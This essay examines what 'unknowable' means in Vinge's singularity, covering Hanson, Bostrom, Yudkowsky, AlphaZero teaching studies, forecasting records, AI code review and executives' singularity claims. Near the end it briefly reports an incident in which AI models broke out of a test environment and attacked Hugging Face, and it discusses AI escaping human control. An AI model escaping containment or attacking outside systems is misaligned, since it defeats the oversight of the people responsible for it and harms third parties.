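Unmodified humans can probably predict or understand some of what comes after. If they knew what a superhuman agent wanted, they could predict some of its results and rule out others, but they could not predict the steps it would take. Whether they could understand those steps afterwards is less certain, because the best evidence comes from chess and mathematics, where success is unusually easy to check.

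Vinge's own statements vary in strength. In his 1993 paper, he called the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In *Singular Visionary*, Kelly (1995) asked him what the word meant, and he replied that "things are completely unknowable beyond that point." Yet in the 1993 paper he also predicted that the world after the singularity would have plenty of uses for minds of roughly human ability, for example inside autonomous devices or as components of larger minds. So he can't have meant that nobody could know anything about that world.

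### Four meanings of "unknowable"

The word can stand for at least four claims:

- No prediction at all: nobody has any reason to think one possible future more likely than another.
- No detailed prediction: people can predict general features of the future, but not particular events or inventions.
- No understanding: people could not grasp what was happening even if somebody patiently explained it.
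- No sense of what it is like: people might understand what the new minds do, but could not imagine being one.

In his 1998 comment, the physicist Michael Nielsen took "unknowable" in the first sense and called the idea ridiculous. He argued that a future is predictable to some degree as soon as we stop giving every outcome the same probability. Before the 1996 election, nobody was certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available evidence made it very likely.

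Total ignorance is also hard to state consistently, because equal probabilities depend on how the outcomes are listed. A person who lists only "humans survive" and "humans die out" gives extinction a probability of one half. If they then divide survival into "humans rule", "humans share power" and "humans live on reservations", the probability of extinction drops to a quarter, although they have learned nothing.

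Either prediction or understanding is possible without the other. Computers have worked out the result of every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and one of the wins takes 549 moves. Anyone can look up that result, but no grandmaster can explain most of the moves. Biologists, by contrast, understand how influenza viruses evolve but can't predict which strain will be dominant in ten years.

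The mailing-list post *Re: The Singularity* argues that Vinge worried about a failure of imagination, not ordinary bad forecasting. People in 1798 and 1898 could not predict the world a century later, but Benjamin Franklin had already thought of preserving bodies for later revival. On this reading, the singularity would be new because people could not even list the right possibilities, let alone say which would happen.

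### Mark Twain and the goldfish

More's *Remembering Vernor Vinge* reprints Vinge's best-known argument for the third claim, which compares Mark Twain with a goldfish. If you brought Twain to 1997 in a time machine, you could explain the modern world to him in a day or two, but a goldfish given the same explanation would stay "permanently clueless". Vinge thought past progress had put people in Twain's position and the singularity would put them in the goldfish's.

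Twain and the goldfish both lack information about 1997, but only the goldfish lacks the ability to understand it. The comparison illustrates that difference well, but it doesn't show that humans would be in the goldfish's position, which is the point in dispute. It also provides little evidence about prediction, since even a goldfish can learn when its owner usually feeds it.

Hanson objected in 1998 that the comparison puts every creature on a single scale of intelligence, where none can understand those far above it. He argued that theories of language, logic and computation point to a threshold instead. Some systems can express only a narrow range of claims, while general systems can express a very wide range and eventually compute a huge variety of results. In his view, a goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, not because people are too far above it.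 Humans can think abstractly, so he expected them to understand much about more capable minds.

Hanson pointed out that some very stupid computer programs can take in almost anything that a person explains in enough detail. He added that physicists had learned a great deal about quantum computers after only a few years of serious work, and that a group can often manage a system too complex for one person. He accepted that the most competitive new minds might require concepts that nobody had yet developed, but he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain them to us.

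The example of stupid programs does little to support his argument. A program can store the statement that water is wet and draw correct conclusions from it, but few people would say that it understands water. If humans could only take in a superhuman design this way, they could repeat it and perhaps use it without knowing why it worked.

Damien Sullivan reached a similar conclusion from universal computation. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation another computer can, given enough time and memory. A person following rules with pencil and paper can do the same. Sullivan therefore thought that superhuman minds would differ from ours as a computer with 16 megabytes of memory differs from one with 4 kilobytes. He compared a difference in kind to the one between a computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence that any mind was that far beyond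 ours.

His condition was that the person has enough time and data, but the time needed could be impossibly long. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁸ operations a second and a person works through them at one a second. One second of the machine's work would take the person about 32 billion years, more than twice the age of the universe.

A person could follow every step and still might not understand the result. The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters, without knowing what they mean. To understand a long computation, people need a summary short enough to hold in mind. They have such summaries for many complicated things, which is why programmers don't have to think about individual transistors. But universal computation doesn't guarantee that every superhuman idea has such a summary. Sullivan himself acknowledged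 that some ideas might have too many parts for human memory, and that he might never find out if he was wrong.

### What Vinge gave up

In his reply to Hanson, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand higher minds in a general way. He relied instead on the milder claim from his two-point summary, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable". He also thought that people might partly understand a superhuman whose self-aware part was no deeper than a person's, like the one resembling Sullivan's chief executive. It would have extraordinarily good intuition but might be unable to explain its own best ideas, just as people can't explain how they recognise a face.

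Hanson accepted that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable" and found the milder wording hard to object to. He thought the remaining dispute was about timing. Most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants a billion years from now may be very hard to imagine, but Vinge expected a comparable change within a few years of the first superhuman AI. The milder wording also claims very little. Quantum mechanics was arguably harder to understand than the steam engine, but nobody called its discovery a singularity for that reason.

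The stronger wording had practical effects. Hanson complained that many of Vinge's fans rebuked anyone who tried to analyse the world after the singularity, and he asked Vinge to rebuke them. Bostrom pointed out that if knowledge of that world were impossible, nobody could tell which present actions would help the singularity go well, so nobody would have a reason to try. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans himself, and that if the transition was slow, such speculation would be a matter of life and death.

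In 1998 Vinge mainly gave up the claim to have a proof. He never abandoned the strong claim itself, and in the same reply to Hanson he said that his intuition still favoured it. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007) calls later events "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". In an interview soon after he retired from teaching, he told Blaschke that the world afterwards would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity." He added in a 2008 interview, which appears in Orban's *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, that this might be moot if people became smarter along the way, but that exception doesn't help unmodified humans.

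### Predicting without understanding

Hal Finney argued, in a post reprinted by Finney and colleagues, that even if humans were as far below superhuman minds as insects are below people, humans might still predict what mattered most to them. It is unfair to ask whether an insect understands people, since it doesn't understand anything in the human sense, but its instincts contain a simple model of the world that can be more or less accurate. A butterfly's model treats people as large animals to avoid, which is correct often enough to be useful, since some people do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have done even better by living off humans, without predicting anything about human politics or art.

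Finney's examples are insects that survived after natural selection had shaped their instincts over millions of generations and removed those whose models were wrong. In the 1870s the Rocky Mountain locust formed some of the largest swarms ever recorded. It was extinct within about thirty years, probably because settlers ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs, a danger that nothing in its past had prepared it for. Humans could reason about a new danger instead of waiting for evolution, but they would also have to get the important parts right the first time.

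Nielsen suggested starting with what no agent can do. Under special relativity, faster-than-light signals would make it possible to send messages into the past, and physicists have good reasons to think such signals are impossible. In 1982 two groups showed that quantum mechanics forbids a machine that copies unknown quantum states, using only facts that physicists had known since the 1920s. People can therefore discover new limits on future technology without knowing what the technology will be, and sometimes without new experiments.

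There are also mathematical limits. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of computing the output of an enormous circuit from a much shorter description of it. The work can grow exponentially with the length of the description. If a case took 2³⁰⁰ steps, even Lloyd's ultimate one-kilogram computer, at 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second, would need about 10³² years. The problem has been proved hard for ordinary deterministic computers. Most specialists suspect that it is also hard for quantum computers, but Nielsen overstated the case slightly when he wrote that this had been proved.

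Vinge partly conceded the point. He recalled once suggesting, perhaps through a character in a story, that after the singularity any goal a human could state and objectively measure could be achieved. He agreed that Nielsen had found clear goals that could not be achieved.

Physical and computational limits leave many outcomes possible. They rule out a spaceship that travels faster than light, but not a dictatorship or a cure for ageing, and an agent that can't solve the hardest cases of a problem exactly may do well enough with approximations. Nielsen called his constraints "arguably not so interesting" and was unsure how much anyone could say about social and political institutions. But he suggested that parts of human life might stay predictable if superintelligent machines want things that people don't compete for, much as humans and bacteria both thrive on the same planet.

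Bostrom thought people could predict far more if they knew what superintelligent agents valued. Humans will create the first superintelligences, or become them, so they should be able to influence what those agents want. A superintelligence would have the technology to reshape the world, and he expected it to keep its most fundamental values rather than replace them with nobler ones. Someone could therefore predict the distant future by asking who will create superintelligence and what those people will value. Each plausible answer corresponds to a state of the world with as much as possible of what is valued, and Bostrom expected history to settle into one of these states. He called this the track hypothesis.

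Someone who knew the right value might still not know what the result would look like. If the agents wanted as much pleasure as possible, working out which arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure could be extremely hard. Even with a correct description of that arrangement, we would not know how the pleasure felt. In this last sense, Bostrom accepted that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he denied that this would stop us from predicting much of their behaviour.

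Bostrom also predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space in an expanding sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Vinge had told Kelly that we might see no aliens because other civilisations had become so weird that nobody could interact with them. Bostrom's prediction conflicted with this explanation, because it implied that such civilisations would have spread. By 1998 Vinge thought that self-destruction was a better explanation than the singularity for why we see no aliens.

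Bostrom's argument is weakest where he infers the agent's values from those of its creators. He allowed that a serious mistake could give a superintelligence unintended values, but he set that case aside. It may be the most important case, because developers shape the behaviour of present AI systems by training and can't simply read the resulting goals out of the network.

### A chess player's moves and the result of the game

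In 1998, Yudkowsky was more pessimistic than Bostrom about predicting life after the singularity. He argued in a comment that evolution, everyday physics and game theory would stop being reliable guides. He answered the question of what that life would be like with "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. Ten years later, he gave one of the clearest explanations of how a weaker mind can predict a stronger one.

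In his 2008 essay "Belief in Intelligence", Yudkowsky considers a game between Garry Kasparov and a much weaker player. As with Deep Blue, a spectator cannot predict every move without playing as well as Kasparov, but can confidently predict that Kasparov will win.

Chess ratings show how large the difference can be. Under the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of

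1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If d is 800, the expected score is 0.99, so the stronger player almost always wins. Now suppose that the spectator can guess each of the stronger player's moves half of the time. The chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion.

Yudkowsky's essay "Expected Creative Surprises", from the same year, shows that a spectator's forecast that Kasparov will win doesn't come from forecasts of his individual moves. Suppose the spectator assigns sensible probabilities to Kasparov's possible moves in every position. A machine that chose moves at random with those probabilities would play badly. If the spectator gave losing blunders even a 10 percent chance on each move, the machine would have less than a 2 percent chance of playing 40 moves without a blunder. Kasparov's moves also surprise the spectator, but because they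 are better than expected. The spectator predicts a win because Kasparov chooses his moves in order to win.

Yudkowsky later called this state of mind "Vingean uncertainty" on the reference site Arbital. It means being unsure what a smarter agent will do but more confident about what its actions will achieve. Engineers who build such agents can't avoid it. Deep Blue's programmers could not check its moves in advance, so they had to trust its method of choosing them.

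The strong Event Horizon view is that people can predict nothing about minds smarter than their own. This is false in chess, and believing it involves confusing the second meaning of "unknowable" with the first.

### When goals or abilities are unknown

The forecast about Kasparov depends on knowing that he wants to win. If he were secretly trying to lose, for example to encourage a child, his skill would make the forecast worse, because he would be better than most people at making a deliberate loss look genuine. Observers who don't know a capable agent's goal can expect it to achieve that goal, but they can't predict what the result will be.

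The forecast also depends on knowing how strong the player is relative to the opponent. If the player could be rated anywhere from 400 points below the opponent to 400 points above, the expected score could be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.91. The same problem arises when several superhuman agents have incompatible goals and nobody knows which agent is strongest.

| | Ability known to be high | Ability unknown |
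|---|---|---|
| Goal known | The agent will probably succeed if success is possible | The agent will try, but may fail |
| Goal unknown | The result will probably suit the agent | Little beyond what physics and mathematics exclude |

Outside games, people may also not know which results are possible. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, however intelligent the players are, but the real world has no complete rulebook. On Arbital, Yudkowsky gives the example of a medieval person wondering how people in the twentieth century might cool a house. This person would not think of an air conditioner, and might not recognise one as a cooling device even from its plans, because the design relies on an unfamiliar connection between pressure and temperature. They could still correctly predict that the house would be cool.

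Someone who knows that an agent will reach its goal also doesn't know most of what else will happen. A spectator can correctly predict checkmate without knowing which pieces will survive. A city's residents would learn very little about how they will be affected from a reliable forecast that a nearby company will maximise its output. For people affected by a superhuman agent's plans, the side effects may matter more than whether the agent succeeds.

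### Can people learn what a superhuman machine knows?

The third meaning of "unknowable" can be partly tested, because chess programs have been superhuman for decades. Lisa Schut and colleagues reported the most direct test in "Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap" (*PNAS*, 2025). They studied AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It had seen no human games, so it could have discovered ideas that people had missed.

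AlphaZero doesn't explain its moves, so the researchers had to look for its ideas in the numbers its neural network produces when it evaluates a position. They searched for patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it considered and rejected. Each pattern was a candidate concept with no name, but the researchers could find chess positions in which it was especially important.

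They then filtered the candidate concepts for those that were teachable and new. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it and checked whether that version chose better moves in new positions of the same type. To test whether a concept was new, they compared the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games with its activity on human games, and kept concepts that the activity on human games accounted for less well.

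Four leading grandmasters took part in the final stage. They first solved a set of positions without help, then studied positions along with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the lines behind them, and finally solved new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often at the end than at the beginning, though some improved much more than others.

The players' improvement is evidence against the goldfish comparison, since no amount of study would help a goldfish, but the evidence is fairly weak. Even if each player had learned nothing and was equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve in one experiment out of sixteen. No control group practised on similar positions without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain could have come from getting used to the puzzles. The players might also have learned only to expect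 strange-looking moves, without understanding what made them good.

The researchers kept only concepts that a weaker program could learn, so the experiment can't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. The pupils were among the best human players in the world, and nobody claims that the lessons brought them close to AlphaZero's strength. Chess also has fixed rules and a small board that teachers and pupils already know, whereas people might need years of preparation to understand even the first example from a superhuman theory of economics.

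Even so, the study suggests that Hanson was right to question whether intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, because people could learn something from a system that beats them every time. A human student of AlphaZero falls somewhere between Twain and the goldfish.

### Knowing that a theorem is true

The difference between knowing that something is true and understanding why is clearer in mathematics than in chess. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an AI model it had not made public, and described them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, the results include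 one on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study prime numbers.

With a correct Lean proof, a person can know that a theorem holds without following the argument. The reader must still check that the formal statement means what it appears to mean. If the author has defined a term wrongly, the software may correctly verify a theorem about something else. But definitions and statements are usually much shorter than proofs, so a person can often inspect them even when the proof is too long to read.

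Understanding the theorem takes more than having software check each line of its proof. Mathematicians want to know why the theorem is true, which parts of the proof are essential, and whether the same idea solves other problems. They can show that they understand by finding a shorter proof, teaching it to students or adapting it to a new case. For the manuscripts without formal proofs, readers have to follow the argument even to find out whether the result is correct.

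Outside mathematicians had barely had time to start checking the 722 manuscripts by 7 October. At two weeks per manuscript, one specialist would need almost 28 years to check them all. A few hundred specialists could finish in a month or two, but only if enough people knew the relevant fields and were willing to stop their own research.

People could fall behind even if they were able to understand each result. Suppose an AI system produced 700 worthwhile papers a month and mathematicians could absorb 100. After a year, 7,200 papers would be waiting, and later work might already depend on them. *Re: The Singularity* predicts something similar. People might eventually understand a superhuman mind in detail, but by then their understanding could be obsolete, just as an old computer might take so long to break a code that the code's owner has already changed the key.

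## How does the choice of definition change forecasts and descriptions?

The choice of definition can move the date of the singularity by years, or leave it without a date, even when everyone agrees about what happens. This is easiest to see in an invented history, because people disagree about the facts of the real one as well as the definition.

### One history, several dates

Suppose research output in year t is 2^t units, so it starts at 1 unit in year 0 and doubles every year. Human experts together can follow 4 units a year. In year 5, an AI agent outperforms every human researcher for the first time.

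Under the finite-time definition, the singularity never happens, because output grows only exponentially. Under the capability-threshold definition, it happens in year 5. If the singularity is the point at which experts can no longer follow everything, it happens in year 2, when output reaches 4 units. By year 5, output is 32 units and the experts can follow an eighth of it.

The last kind of date also depends on the observer:

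| Observer | Units the observer can follow in year t | When output overtakes the observer |
|---|---|---|
| A casual reader | 0.5 | Year −1 |
| Human experts | 4 | Year 2 |
| Experts whose capacity doubles every two years | 4 × 2^(t/2) | Year 4 |
| An upgraded agent | 4 × 2^t | Never |

The casual reader had already fallen behind the research a year before the history begins, and Chislenko described most people as being in that position in 1998. The upgraded agent can always follow four times as much research as is produced.

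Even for a single observer, the date depends on what counts as falling behind. If the experts count as having lost track only when they can follow less than half of the research, their date moves from year 2 to year 3. If the standard is less than a tenth, output must pass 40 units, which happens about a third of the way through year 5. This is the only one of the three standards under which the agent surpasses the experts before they lose track.

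Anyone who knows the growth law can forecast the amount of research in any year. Year 10, for example, will bring 1,024 units, although the experts will be able to follow only 0.4 percent of them. Depending on the definition, a journalist in year 3 could correctly report that the singularity happened last year, that it is two years away, or that it will never happen.

### What a forecaster has to specify

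A forecast about growth needs a quantity, a growth law and the range over which the law should hold. "Output will double every year until year 20" could prove wrong in year 6. "Progress will keep accelerating" is much harder to refute, because its defender can always switch to another quantity or wait longer.

To predict when machines will cross a capability threshold, a forecaster has to list the tasks, set a pass mark and state how much help the machine may have. To predict a horizon, the forecaster has to specify an observer, a subject and a way to measure whether the observer can still follow it. For example, a forecaster might predict that by 2035 fewer than half of the professors in a branch of mathematics will be able to explain the main idea behind that year's most important theorem in their field. Examiners could check this prediction, but not one that only says mathematics will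 become incomprehensible.

Most public forecasting questions about advanced AI concern thresholds, and their wording makes a large difference to the forecasts. The forecasting website Metaculus has two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), one about when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive and the other about the first general AI system.

The first question requires a single system that can pass a fairly easy conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The second requires a system that can pass a harder, two-hour conversation test, score high on academic and programming questions, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions. A system that surpassed every living mathematician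 could therefore fail to meet the second question's criteria because it couldn't control the robot well enough to assemble the car.

A forecaster who applied the same view of AI progress to both questions would therefore normally give the second a later date. The first date also depends on somebody organising a suitable replacement for the Loebner Prize, a contest that no longer runs, because the question takes its conversation test from it. Neither question requires a machine to be better than the best humans, so neither forecast gives a date for the singularity in Good's sense.

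Conditions attached to a question can also change the forecast date. Suppose a survey asks when AGI will arrive, assuming it arrives before 2100. A forecaster who thinks there is a 60 percent chance of AGI by 2100 might give 2060 as a median estimate. That implies only a 30 percent chance of AGI by 2060, so the forecaster would give a later year if the survey dropped the assumption.

The wording can make a threshold depend on observers. If the survey asked when most experts will agree that AGI exists, a machine could meet the standard for AGI and still not count until most experts were convinced.

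A gap between two published dates for AGI can therefore reflect differences in the questions asked as well as disagreement about AI. If the questions differ enough, one forecaster could give both dates without contradiction.

### How far ahead experts have seen

Forecasting records offer a way to measure a prediction horizon. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament that included four questions about AI results that could be checked by mid-2025. Three concerned scores on benchmarks, or standard tests. The fourth asked when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, which AI systems did in July 2025. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, people who had ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. The institute later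 calculated how likely each group had thought the actual results were:

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

To get a horizon from these figures, we have to decide how wrong a forecast must be to count as a failure. If a group fails when it gives the actual result less than a 10 percent chance, then about three years ahead, the superforecasters failed on three of the four questions and the experts on one. With a 5 percent cut-off, the superforecasters failed only on the Olympiad question and the experts on none. By either standard, the experts had a longer horizon on this subject.

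The table is good evidence that both groups underestimated progress, but weaker evidence of a horizon. All four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. The errors are also all in the same direction, and anyone who knows that experts tend to underestimate progress can adjust for it. If the future were unpredictable, experts would overestimate progress about as often as they underestimated it.

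Assuming that change is linear could produce errors of this kind. Yudkowsky's account of the Accelerating Change school starts from the observation that human intuitions about change are linear. In the invented history, output rises by 2 units between years 1 and 2. Someone who expected the same increase every year would predict 10 units for year 5, less than a third of the actual 32, even though output follows a simple law.

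The record also can't show whether people understood the results once they had them, though human judges read and graded the AI's Olympiad solutions in the normal way. It doesn't test Vinge's strong claim either, because that claim is about the world after superhuman minds exist, and these forecasts were about human researchers' progress towards them.

### Code that people no longer read

Whether people can keep up with machines is easier to measure in jobs where they have to inspect the machines' output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied an unnamed software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The official measure was merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally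 reviews before it is merged into the product.

The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI. Active developers were submitting 44.3 pull requests a month each, up from 21.2 in early 2025, so the company roughly met its target.

Reviewers did not keep pace. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people acting as reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that people looked at fell, and software took over much of the checking:

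| Kind of review | Share before | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

In absolute numbers, however, people reviewed more code than before. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number that people looked at rose from about 89 to 211, the number they commented on rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no human looked at rose from about 11 to 99.

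Whether and when the humans at this company passed their horizon depends on how it is defined. If it means that machines review a larger share of the code than people do, they passed it within a few months of June 2025. If it means that people comment on less than half of the changes, they had already passed it before the company told anyone to use AI. If it means that people look at less than half of the changes, they had not passed it by April 2026.

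The study measures how the company used its reviewers' attention, not how much they could understand. Managers sent more of the work to automated review when they could have hired more reviewers or slowed the work down, and late in the period they let some changes through without any human approval. Human review of AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer than review of comparable changes by the same authors, but needed no more rounds of revision.

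Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and AI-written changes were not unusually likely to be followed by bug fixes. He and his colleagues warn that these measures of quality miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The company had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so they treat its productivity gains as an upper bound on what other companies should expect.

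The same data show how much a growth forecast depends on the chosen quantity. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on one AI coding tool rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, which would look like an explosion if plotted. Output, measured in pull requests per developer, rose about 1.7 times over the same period.

### Has the singularity already begun?

Several heads of AI companies have recently said that the singularity is under way. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He never defines the singularity, so a reader has to test the claim against each possible meaning.

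Altman's claim is false if he means that progress is about to become infinite, but he doesn't seem to mean that. He describes technological progress as exponential, "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. This is the same effect as Kelly's mirage, but Kelly used it to argue that the singularity never arrives. Altman's claim is also false if it means that a machine already surpasses every human, since he wrote that humanity was only close to building superintelligence. He said that ChatGPT was "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who has ever lived, but his reason was that hundreds of millions of people relied on it, which is better evidence of influence than of intelligence.

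If "event horizon" means the limit of foresight, Altman's own forecasts count against his use of the term. He expected AI systems that could find novel insights in 2026 and perhaps robots that could do real-world tasks in 2027. He was also confident that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes. He found it hard to imagine what people would have discovered by 2035, which is reasonable for particular discoveries, but a forecaster in 1925 could have said the same about 1935.

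The claim is true if it means only that AI tools help people build better AI. Altman calls this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguishes it from a system that rewrites its own code without help. But as Damien Sullivan pointed out, such a loop was already running in 1998, so it does not mark a new era. Altman's suggestion that AI might let researchers do a decade's worth of research in a year is more useful, because they could compare it with their actual rate of progress.

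In July 2026 Altman went further, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and adding, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The essay had described a singularity that happens bit by bit, which leaves no particular moment to point to.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has made similar announcements for most of 2026. In January he called the singularity "a point of no return, similar to an event horizon" and said that we had entered it, according to LaPresse (2026). Continued progress can't confirm this, because people may have been able to turn back and chosen not to. A lasting worldwide halt to AI development could refute it.

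A few weeks later, Musk spoke only of the "very early stages of the singularity", Fortune (2026) reports. He was reacting to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents talk to one another, and remarked that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the sun's power. If energy use is the measure, the process has barely started. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts and the sun produces about 4 × 10²⁶, so consumption would have to double about 44 times to match the sun's output.

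By the summer Musk had given a reason for his claim. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes him as saying that "AI is already superhuman at many things" and that we are in the singularity. AI is superhuman at many things, but it follows that we are in the singularity only if a few superhuman abilities are enough, and under Good's definition they are not.

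Musk's record as a forecaster is poor. According to Electrek (2026), he predicted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when it didn't. This is a reason to distrust the dates he predicts, but it doesn't show whether a statement about the present is true.

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, closed a presentation at Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that we are in the "foothills of the singularity". He told Semafor afterwards that he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in". If so, the singularity has begun by definition, and no evidence could count against it. This definition also fits badly with his metaphor, which suggests that we have not yet reached the singularity.

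In a talk reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis said that ten years from now we will realise that we were standing in the foothills. Nobody can check that until 2036, and even then the answer will depend on how people describe their past. His other forecasts are easier to test. He told Axios (*DeepMind CEO*, 2026) that AGI could arrive in four years or sooner, which can be checked around 2030 if someone fixes a definition of AGI first. At Stanford he also said that AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. If the Industrial Revolution took about eighty years, that means ten times its impact in about eight. Economists could look for this in figures for output or wages, though Hassabis does not say how he measures impact.

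Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential". His term at least specifies a type of growth, and anyone who uses it correctly is not predicting a finite-time singularity.

Critics of these claims use other definitions. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require AI to escape human control, set its own goals and sustain itself. He was responding to the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Jackson pointed out that the models were still pursuing a task people had given them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

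The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of these executives has defined the term, then tries several definitions. He argues that people have not merged with machines and can still switch AI off. His strongest test is a list of ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should be able to do, taken from an earlier bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage. He counted no more than two that AI could do. Other people might choose different tasks, but they can repeat his count. His view that people can still see into the future is less well supported, mainly because he doesn't say how far or about what.

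Loss of control is distinct from all three main meanings of the singularity. Good hoped that an ultraintelligent machine would be docile. If it were, he would say that his intelligence explosion had begun, while Jackson would say that there was no singularity. Conversely, a fairly unintelligent computer virus can escape its creators' control, pursue a goal and spread for years.

A single news article can contain two definitions. The Axios article with Musk's remark defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. It then reports that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the computing infrastructure, so full self-improvement has not arrived. It ends by saying that AI's architects increasingly believe the event horizon is already behind us. A small contribution from AI would be enough to meet the first definition,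 while an event horizon implies a change that is much harder to reverse or see past.

### Does history speed up, or only our memory of it?

People who say that the singularity is close often point to a long history of accelerating change, but the acceleration may partly reflect which events people remember. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, presents both sides. He first lists major developments over 40,000 years and finds that the intervals between them keep halving. With a human lifetime set at 80 years, he places the events at

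2040 − 80 × 2ⁿ

where n falls from 9 to 0 and then becomes negative. Agriculture appears 128 lifetimes before 2040, writing 64, printing in China 16, the first steam engines 4 and commercial computers 1. The remaining intervals add up to a finite time, so the series converges in 2040.

Schmidhuber then gives reasons to distrust his own list. He was born in 1963 and very much wanted to see the convergence, so he might have picked events that put it within his lifetime. One of the most recent entries is a mathematical theory of AI from his own field, and he wonders whether anyone will consider it a milestone.

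He suggests that people and societies may give equal space in memory to periods that double in length as they get older. Suppose an important event happens every ten years. The period from one to two lifetimes ago contains 8 of these events, and the period from four to eight lifetimes ago contains 32. If a history book has room for one event from each period, it will leave out 7 from the first and 31 from the second. The events in the book will seem to come faster and faster, although their real rate never changed.

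On this account, history always appears to converge close to the historian's own time. Schmidhuber imagines someone in 1525 who considers three recent breakthroughs: Western printing around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, to 12, 6, 3 years and so on, that person would expect history to converge around 1540.

One way to test this is to compare lists of milestones compiled in 1525, 1800 and 2000. They should all point to about the same date if history is really converging on 2040, but to a later date with each list if memory creates the pattern. Schmidhuber's historian of 1525 is hypothetical, so the example illustrates the test without providing a result. Schmidhuber notes that Kurzweil used lists from several historians to support a similar conclusion, but chose only contemporary historians.

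The old entries barely constrain the date in any case. Schmidhuber allows an error of about 10 percent, which for agriculture is roughly a thousand years, so moving the convergence from 2040 to 2100 would hardly affect their fit. The date depends mainly on the last few entries, which historians have had the least time to judge.

*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar argument, which its author first published in 2012. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his chart of milestones because it was as important as the internet, and he asked whether Thomas Edison would have agreed. He suggested that there might be no large-scale acceleration, because the importance of events fades as they recede into the past.

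Measured quantities are good evidence against that stronger suggestion. Demographers estimate that world population reached 1 billion around 1804, 2 billion in 1927, 4 billion in 1974 and 8 billion in 2022. The first of these doublings took 123 years and the next took 47. The earliest figure is rough, but no plausible error would remove the difference, and births add to the population whether or not anyone remembers them. The acceleration was therefore real, at least for population.

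The population's last doubling took 48 years, so its growth had stopped accelerating. A bias in memory would make history seem to speed up right to the present, whether or not it had. Counts can show a trend ending as well as beginning, which makes them better evidence than a list of milestones. METR's measurements of AI also don't depend on anyone's memory, though people still choose which tasks to include.

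Measurements of particular quantities can't justify the 2040 date, because they don't show which events are milestones. Schmidhuber's formula puts a milestone at 2020, which was still in the future when he wrote, so he left the entry open. Many people in 2021 would have chosen the pandemic, people in 2026 might choose large language models, and a historian in 2300 might choose neither.

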